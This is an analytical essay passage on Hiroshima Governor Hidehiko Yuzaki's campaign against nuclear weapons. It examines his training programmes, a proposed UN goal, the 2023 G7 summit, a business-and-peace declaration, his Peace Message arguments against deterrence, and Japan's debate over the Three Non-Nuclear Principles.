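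Yuzaki thought this work was urgent. In *Hiroshima's Commitment to Cultivating the Next Generation of Leaders* (2024), he wrote that the survivors were over 85 on average and that several thousand were dying every year. He said more than 20,000 people a year learn about these subjects through Hiroshima. That figure covers far more than the academy, since he also had in mind courses by the UN's training institute and Japan's aid agency, both of which the prefecture supports.

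He added that many graduates went on to become diplomats, UN staff or campaigners. This is probably true, but he gave no numbers, and people who apply for a course on nuclear weapons are often heading for such careers already. Any effect on policy would also take decades, because someone who attends at 22 is unlikely to have much say over a country's defence before 45 or 50. Training may still be the prefecture's best long-term option, because a nuclear-armed government gives up nothing by letting its students attend, whereas sending officials to negotiate is a political decision.

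### A UN goal for after 2030

In 2015 the UN's members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) on matters such as poverty, health and climate, to be met by 2030. None of them concerns nuclear weapons, and Yuzaki wanted the next set of goals to include their abolition. In January 2021, in his *Greetings by the Governor at 2021 Doomsday Clock Announcement Event*, he told an international audience that Hiroshima would try to get all UN members to adopt abolition as a new target.

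The reasoning is that disarmament needs more participants. A small group of diplomats and soldiers handles arms control, and the nuclear-armed states can block almost anything. The SDGs have reached companies, schools, city governments and charities that never follow an NPT conference. If governments treated nuclear weapons as a threat to human survival and the environment, as well as a security matter, many more people would have a reason to press for abolition. The SDGs also come with targets and indicators, so a new goal might oblige governments to report regularly on their progress, which the Hiroshima Report already has a method for measuring.

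To promote the idea, the prefecture looked for a "Group of Friends", the UN's term for an informal group of states that support a cause. In an interview with Nagayama (2022), *Expectations and requests of Hiroshima as host of G7 summit*, Yuzaki discussed plans for a meeting of officials from such states in the fiscal year beginning in April 2023. The UN's Pact for the Future, adopted in 2024, later gave the campaign some useful language. Under Action 25, governments promised to advance the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. But the Pact is separate from the development goals and does not guarantee that the next set will include this one.

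In 2026 the goal was still a proposal. Governments had not yet agreed on what would replace the SDGs, and UN members plan to discuss sustainable development beyond 2030 at a summit in September 2027.

The main difficulty is that the UN adopted the SDGs by consensus, and the nuclear-armed states would have a say in any successor. According to the 2026 Hiroshima Report, no country openly opposes eliminating nuclear weapons, so a vaguely worded goal may well be possible. In 2025, 147 countries voted for a fairly mild Japanese resolution on building a common roadmap towards that aim, but China, Russia and North Korea voted against it. A goal with a deadline would meet much more resistance. The NPT already obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and it isn't obvious why a non-binding goal would move them when the treaty has not. The campaign's best hope is that wider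 public pressure would persuade them, which is hard to test in advance.

### The G7 summit of May 2023

When Japan chose Hiroshima for the 2023 G7 summit, Yuzaki asked Prime Minister Kishida directly to arrange a dialogue between the leaders and hibakusha. He told Nagayama that he wanted the leaders to understand what the bombing had done, and thought that even one or two steps towards abolition would be worthwhile. He also hoped to show the leaders local research on using carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, and to show foreign journalists the region's culture and food.

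The leaders spent about 40 minutes in the Peace Memorial Museum, out of view of the press, and met one survivor, Keiko Ogura. The meeting Yuzaki got was short, and Kishida might well have arranged it anyway, since he represented Hiroshima in parliament and had made disarmament one of his own causes.

The leaders then issued a statement on disarmament, the Hiroshima Vision, in which they committed themselves to the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. They also wrote that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to deter aggression and prevent war. The statement did not mention the TPNW. Many survivors were angry. Nihon Hidankyo, the national confederation of survivors' groups, objected that the leaders had defended deterrence in the city where the first bomb fell. Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor who has campaigned for decades, called the summit a failure.

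Yuzaki was much kinder than the survivors, writing in 2024 that the leaders had "confronted the reality of nuclear weapons use and pledged to abolish them." The first claim is fair, as far as an outsider can judge, but the second is too generous. The statement contained no date for abolition and no new cuts, so the survivors' reading is closer to the text. The visit may have affected some of the leaders personally, but by 2025 Britain was preparing to buy fighter jets that can carry nuclear weapons, and France was debating whether its own arsenal should protect its European allies.

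### Business, peace and generative AI

Yuzaki, a former businessman, also tried to win over companies. The prefecture has held forums on business and peace since 2013. It held the forum on 30 and 31 May 2025 with HOPe and the newspaper publisher Nikkei. Admission was free, and the hall had room for 300 people. Takeshi Niinami, then head of the drinks company Suntory and of a national association of executives, led the committee that advised on the programme.

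The forum's main product was Hiroshima Prefecture's *2025 Hiroshima Declaration* (2025). The declaration adds peace to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures that many investors already use to judge companies, making ESGP. It asks companies to stop activities that fuel conflict and to publish what they do for peace, and asks investors to include peace in their criteria. It also includes guidelines for governments, researchers, charities and consumers.

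The basic idea is sensible. War raises the price of energy and shipping, so most companies have an interest in preventing it, and ESG did persuade many firms to treat pollution as their own problem. But the drafters proposed no way to measure peace, which is harder to quantify than carbon emissions, even though they acknowledged that ESG was losing support partly because people did not know how to measure it. It is unclear how an investor should rate a company that sells air defences to Ukraine. A supporter of deterrence could even argue that a firm building nuclear submarines deserves a high score. The declaration could have settled the submarine case by asking investors to avoid companies that make nuclear weapons, as some investors already do, but it does not.

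The programme published by Nikkei (2025) scheduled the declaration's adoption for the first half hour of the forum, before any of the debates. The two days of discussion therefore publicised the text but could hardly have shaped it. Niinami called the declaration a starting point, which seems right. It shows that some prominent executives were willing to sign, but only changes in how investors choose companies would show that it had a further effect.

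Yuzaki made his clearest recorded remark on AI at this event. According to Nikkei Asia's *2025 Hiroshima Business Forum for Global Peace* (2025), a sponsored report, he said that growing geopolitical risks and the spread of generative AI made a foundation of peace across borders and sectors essential for solving global problems. He did not explain how the technology endangers peace or propose any rules for it. The declaration goes slightly further, listing ethical problems, deepfakes and cybersecurity threats alongside the benefits, and recommending ethical guidelines. Niinami made the boldest proposal, an international framework for AI like the one for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The report does not indicate whether Yuzaki agreed.

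Ten months earlier, on 9 and 10 July 2024, Hiroshima had hosted a larger discussion of AI, the AI Ethics for Peace conference, which more than 150 people attended. Its four organisers were the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. Sixteen new signatories joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In the *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), the participants warned of "a real danger" that governments would leave the use of nuclear weapons to the judgment of AI.

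There is no sign that Yuzaki had any part in that warning, though it is consistent with his work. He is not in the advance programme, which lists Prime Minister Kishida among the opening speakers, or in the releases by Religions for Peace Japan, the Holy See Press Office and the Rome Call organisation. AFP (2024) and Religion News Service, whose report appeared in Christian Today (2024), do not mention him either. The mayor of Hiroshima City, Kazumi Matsui (2024), sent the letter of welcome. No message from the governor to the conference has come to light, so the conference gives no evidence of his views on AI.

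## His argument against nuclear deterrence, 2018–2025

Yuzaki made his case against nuclear deterrence mainly in his Peace Messages, the speeches he gave at the annual 6 August ceremony. Each lasts a few minutes and opens with a prayer for the dead, so he could add only a point or two a year. Together, the speeches from 2018 to 2025 form a real argument, though some of its premises are much stronger than others.

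### Seven years of speeches

In *Peace Message by Hidehiko Yuzaki, Governor of Hiroshima Prefecture* (2018), he asked his listeners how they would explain deterrence to their children. His own explanation was roughly that we don't get on with the neighbours, so we have set a bomb that can kill their whole family, and they have set one for us. In this version, nobody will press the button because nobody wants to die, and the bombs will probably not go off by mistake. He wanted the world to free itself from this "yoke" and build a new security strategy. The story shows well how strange the arrangement is, but a listener could find the arrangement horrible and still think it keeps both families alive.

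The 2021 *Peace Message* was about neglected risks. Specialists had warned of a pandemic, governments had not prepared, and more than four million people had died of COVID-19. Yuzaki said that former ministers and officers once responsible for nuclear weapons were giving similar warnings about them. The comparison is a fair reason to take the warnings seriously, but not a way to estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

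After Russia invaded Ukraine, he turned to the psychology of leaders. In his 2022 *Peace Message*, he described the belief that human reason has limits as conservative. Leaders had ordered mass killings throughout history, so he thought it wise to expect that another would, and to get rid of nuclear weapons first. He saw "no logical basis" for assuming that leaders would always be rational enough not to use them.

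Others in Japan drew the opposite lesson from Ukraine. Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister, argued that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had belonged to NATO. According to the Stimson Center's *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*, he wanted Japan to discuss "nuclear sharing", in which a country hosts American nuclear weapons, as some NATO members do. Yuzaki answered this argument in the 2023 *Peace Message*, saying that Russia had been able to invade because its nuclear weapons kept others from stopping it. He cited the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that when nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous, smaller wars become safer to start. He also asked supporters of deterrence how they would take responsibility for all human lives if it failed.

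His account of Ukraine is plausible. The political scientist Atsushi Ishida (2023), in *G７広島ビジョンと国民の生命・身体・財産の安全*, notes that President Putin put his nuclear forces on alert three days after the invasion began and that NATO refused Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone. But if Russia's weapons held NATO back, deterrence worked for Russia. Yuzaki can't claim both that deterrence protects an aggressor and that it is mere imagination. He could consistently say that it often works but isn't reliable enough to stake human survival on, which is the best reading of his later speeches.

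Later in 2023 he spoke at the second meeting of TPNW members. In *Second Panel Discussion Presentation by Hiroshima Prefecture*, he called the power of nuclear weapons to intimidate an opponent "only a fictional belief". He took the idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he quoted on his slides, *Thematic Debate*. On a slide headed "Risks due to accidents and AI", he warned that adding emerging technologies to nuclear weapons systems raises the risk of unintended use, but he did not develop the point in the speech. His two proposals were research into security without nuclear deterrence and the campaign for a UN goal after 2030.

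In the *Peace Message* of 2024 he argued against people who call themselves realists. He described prehistoric skulls and hip bones with arrowheads stuck in them, and said that people had used every weapon they ever invented, "without exception". His example was chemical weapons, which people still use despite a ban. His claim is too strong, because the hydrogen bomb has existed since the early 1950s and nobody has used one in war. Chemical weapons are also an awkward example, because the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation.

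### The 2025 version

He gave the fullest version in his last Peace Message, *Governor's Greeting at 2025 Hiroshima City Peace Memorial Ceremony*. It has five premises:

1. Deterrence exists only in people's minds. It is a "fiction", unlike gravity.
2. It assumes that leaders make rational decisions, and they do not always do so.
3. It has failed repeatedly since the Peloponnesian War in ancient Greece. Japan, for example, started the Pacific War against a much stronger enemy.
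4. Nuclear deterrence has also come close to failing. On several occasions, people prevented a catastrophe only by breaking protocol or refusing to launch.
5. A nuclear war could do damage from which humanity and the earth would never recover.

He concluded that the world must remove nuclear weapons from deterrence. He said deterrence itself may be necessary to prevent wars, and that it also includes soft power and diplomacy. He explained the fifth premise by reversing a famous line of Chinese poetry in which the nation lies in ruins but the mountains and rivers remain. After a nuclear war, he said, the nation might remain in name while its land and people were gone.

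The first premise attracted attention but adds little to the argument. Harari also counts money and laws as fictions, and people rely on both every day. A shared belief can be very stable, and the missiles behind deterrence are real. The argument depends on how often the belief fails and what happens when it does, and therefore on the other four premises.

The fourth is the most important, because it is the only one about how nuclear deterrence itself has performed. Yuzaki named no incidents, but one that fits occurred in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Scott Sagan, who sat on the prefecture's 2011 committee, had made accidents and organisational failures central to his criticism of nuclear deterrence in the 1990s. The usual remedy for doubtful deterrence is to make the threat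 more credible. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes may do that, but it also gives officers like Petrov less time to find out that an alarm is false.

### How much depends on the odds

Yuzaki put no number on the chance of failure. Suppose, purely as an illustration and not as his estimate, that nuclear deterrence has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.99. The chance of getting through 80 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 0.45, which leaves a chance of about 55 percent of at least one failure. Other rates give very different results:

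| Assumed chance of failure each year | Chance of at least one failure in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war is good evidence against the yearly rate in the last row, which would have given the world less than a 2 percent chance of such a record. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the two rates above it. The chance of such a record is 92 percent at a yearly rate of 0.1 percent and 45 percent at 1 percent, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. Near-misses are a reason to move the estimate towards the higher rate, but nobody knows how far.

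The illustration also bears on his 2024 claim that someone will "surely" use nuclear weapons again as long as they exist. At any constant rate this is eventually true, although at 0.1 percent a year the chance would take almost 700 years to pass one half. If the rate fell over time, the claim might never become true. A risk that started at 1 percent a year and halved every 20 years would add up to only about a one-in-four chance, however long the weapons existed. So a defender of deterrence can accept most of his premises and answer that governments should make the weapons safer. Yuzaki's best response is the fifth premise, because an 8 percent chance is still very high if the loss is permanent.

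### Peace since 1945

Shigeru Ishiba, prime minister when Yuzaki gave his 2025 speech, had defended deterrence in Yoshida's interview with him, *「核の傘」の実効性、日米で検証を* (2018). He said it was basically right that war does not happen when the two sides are equally strong. His main example was the Cold War's "balance of terror". He saw the same logic between the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan.

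The Cold War is the strongest evidence against Yuzaki's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union went through several crises that might have led to war in an earlier century, but they never fought each other openly. India and Pakistan provide weaker support for deterrence, because they fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and attacked each other again in May 2025.

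Deterrence may not explain all of the restraint, either. Ishida points out that in the 1950s the United States seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Indochina. The expected enemy was China, which had no nuclear weapons yet, so fear of Chinese nuclear weapons cannot explain why the United States held back. Fear of China's ally, the Soviet Union, may have been part of the reason, though.

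Fujiwara, the political scientist who chaired the Round Table, conceded more to supporters of deterrence than Yuzaki did. In a lecture in August 2025, which the prefecture summarised in *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*, he accepted that deterrence between two nuclear powers may work and that having the weapons may prevent a nuclear attack. But he said that they do not prevent conventional aggression, which can always escalate into nuclear war. Shintani quoted him telling reporters three days later, after the Round Table, that the benefits of possessing nuclear weapons "never outweigh the risks". The lecture supports a weaker conclusion, because if deterrence between two nuclear powers works, the weapons have a real benefit, and whether the risk is larger depends on how often deterrence fails, which is unknown.

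Another objection is that failures of deterrence before 1945 are weak evidence about nuclear weapons. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that leaders can easily misjudge who will win a conventional war but can hardly misjudge what a nuclear war would do to them. Japan's leaders in 1941 hoped that early victories would bring the United States to negotiate, but they could not have hoped for that against an enemy able to destroy Tokyo within the hour.

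Yuzaki replied in 2022 that the flaw lies in human beings, and that the weapons have not changed them. Examples from the nuclear age would have supported him better. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. These attacks show that leaders will take risks against a nuclear power, but because neither led to nuclear war, they don't show that leaders will risk their country's destruction. Waltz's objection therefore weakens the third premise considerably, but it doesn't apply to accidents.

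### The world after abolition

Even if deterrence is dangerous, abolition could be too. The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, argued in 2009 that many countries in a world without nuclear weapons would keep plans to rebuild them quickly. In a crisis, each would fear that a rival might finish first, and whichever did would be tempted to strike before the others caught up.

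Yuzaki partly answered this at the TPNW meeting, where he said that nuclear-armed countries might give up their arsenals once a new security system kept them acceptably safe, so that system has to come first. But he did not say in these speeches how inspectors would catch a country that cheated, or who would stop it.

In 2025 he asked the world to spend a tenth of the cost of nuclear deterrence on designing such a system. He put the cost of deterrence at more than 14 trillion yen a year and gave no source, but the figure fits ICAN's estimates of about $91 billion for 2023 and $100 billion for 2024. In 2024 he had asked for the same share for abolition work in general, so the later request is more precise. Still, a tenth would be 1.4 trillion yen a year, far more than researchers could sensibly spend on studies. That sum would make sense only if it also paid for things like inspection, dismantling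 warheads or conventional defences.

The prefecture had already paid for some of the studies. It began working with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2017 and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, in 2023. The RUSI study, *核抑止への世界的な依存の削減*, recommends reducing the role of nuclear weapons step by step, starting by narrowing the set of threats they are meant to deter. SIPRI's Wilfred Wan proposed seeking a freeze of North Korea's programme, in exchange for sanctions relief, before asking for complete disarmament. Both proposals are sensible and governments could try them soon, but they would leave nuclear deterrence in place for years, which made the research Yuzaki sponsored more cautious than his speeches.

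### Three nuclear-armed neighbours

The question of deterrence is more urgent for Japan because the country faces what the French institute Ifri (2026) calls "three nuclear fronts": China, North Korea and Russia. Like Yuzaki, the conservative newspaper Sankei argued from the bombing of Hiroshima, but it reached the opposite conclusion. Its editorial *PM's Flower Tribute at Hiroshima* (2022) argued that a prime minister who knows what happened there has a duty to prevent another attack, and that this requires a stronger deterrent.

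Fujiwara's answer was that the American nuclear umbrella cannot be considered effective. He said that deterrence requires the ability to fight, a clear intention to do so and a threat that the enemy understands. An ally has most reason to doubt the intention, because an American president would have to risk American cities to avenge a Japanese one. The doubt is reasonable, but it is a risky argument for abolitionists because someone who accepts it may decide that Japan needs its own bomb. In December 2025 a senior security official told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government had to reaffirm its pledge never to acquire them (Arab News, *Japan reaffirms no-nukes pledge after senior official suggests acquiring weapons*, 2025).

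The largest gap in Yuzaki's case is that his speeches do not explain how Japan should protect itself while its neighbours keep their nuclear weapons. He wanted all nuclear-armed states to disarm, which would solve the problem, but China is building more weapons. His argument is a much stronger reason for the nuclear powers to work together to end their reliance on deterrence than for Japan to leave the US nuclear umbrella on its own.

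### The Three Non-Nuclear Principles

The national government moved away from Yuzaki's position during these years. Days before the 2024 ceremony, Japan and the United States reaffirmed extended deterrence, which AP's *Hiroshima governor says nuclear disarmament must be tackled as a pressing issue* (2024) describes as a shift from Japan's earlier reluctance to discuss the subject openly. At the ceremony, Prime Minister Kishida promised "realistic and practical measures."

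In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. In November 2025 Japanese media reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was considering a review of the third. On 18 November, ten days before he left office, Yuzaki said at a press conference that Japan should uphold all three, according to CGTN's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki leaders urge Japan to uphold non-nuclear principles*. He added that relying on nuclear weapons for security was dangerous and that the government should look for a way out of deterrence.

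Yuzaki's position was at least consistent, because he opposed both the American nuclear umbrella and the entry of nuclear weapons into Japan. The government has accepted the umbrella while keeping the weapons off Japanese soil, and critics of the third principle can fairly ask whether the two are compatible. Itsunori Onodera, a former defence minister, pointed to the umbrella when he called for a debate, as Kyodo News reported in *Ex-defense chief stresses need to debate Japan's no-nuke policy*.

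In July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that nuclear weapons were a topic "we cannot avoid". In an Asahi Shimbun poll that April, 75 percent of respondents wanted to keep the principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them (cited in Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The result favours Yuzaki's side on the principles, but many of the 75 percent may also want American protection. After survivors in Hiroshima criticised him, Koizumi said he strongly sympathised with their wish for a world without nuclear weapons (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan's Koizumi Backs Nuke-Free World after Controversy*).

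Governor Yokota continued her predecessor's argument against deterrence in her first *Peace Message*, in August 2026. She said that deterrence works only on the premise that someone will ultimately use the weapons, and that pursuing it was "triggering new wars". She dropped the word "fiction" and the request for a tenth of the money, and did not mention the Three Principles.

By November the government was considering a written exception that would let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The idea goes back to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that if Japan's safety depended on a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide. Later governments kept to his statement. In *非核三原則と原潜*, the campaigner Akira Kawasaki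 (2026) notes that Takaichi has ruled out both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing, which leaves such port calls as the real issue.

The exception would therefore change less than the headlines suggest, though putting it in the national security strategy would make it easier to use. A 90-year-old Nagasaki survivor objected in NCC's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026) that exceptions gain power once they exist. The government plans to settle the wording by the end of 2026. It may also remove the reference to the non-nuclear principles from the preamble to its arms export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).
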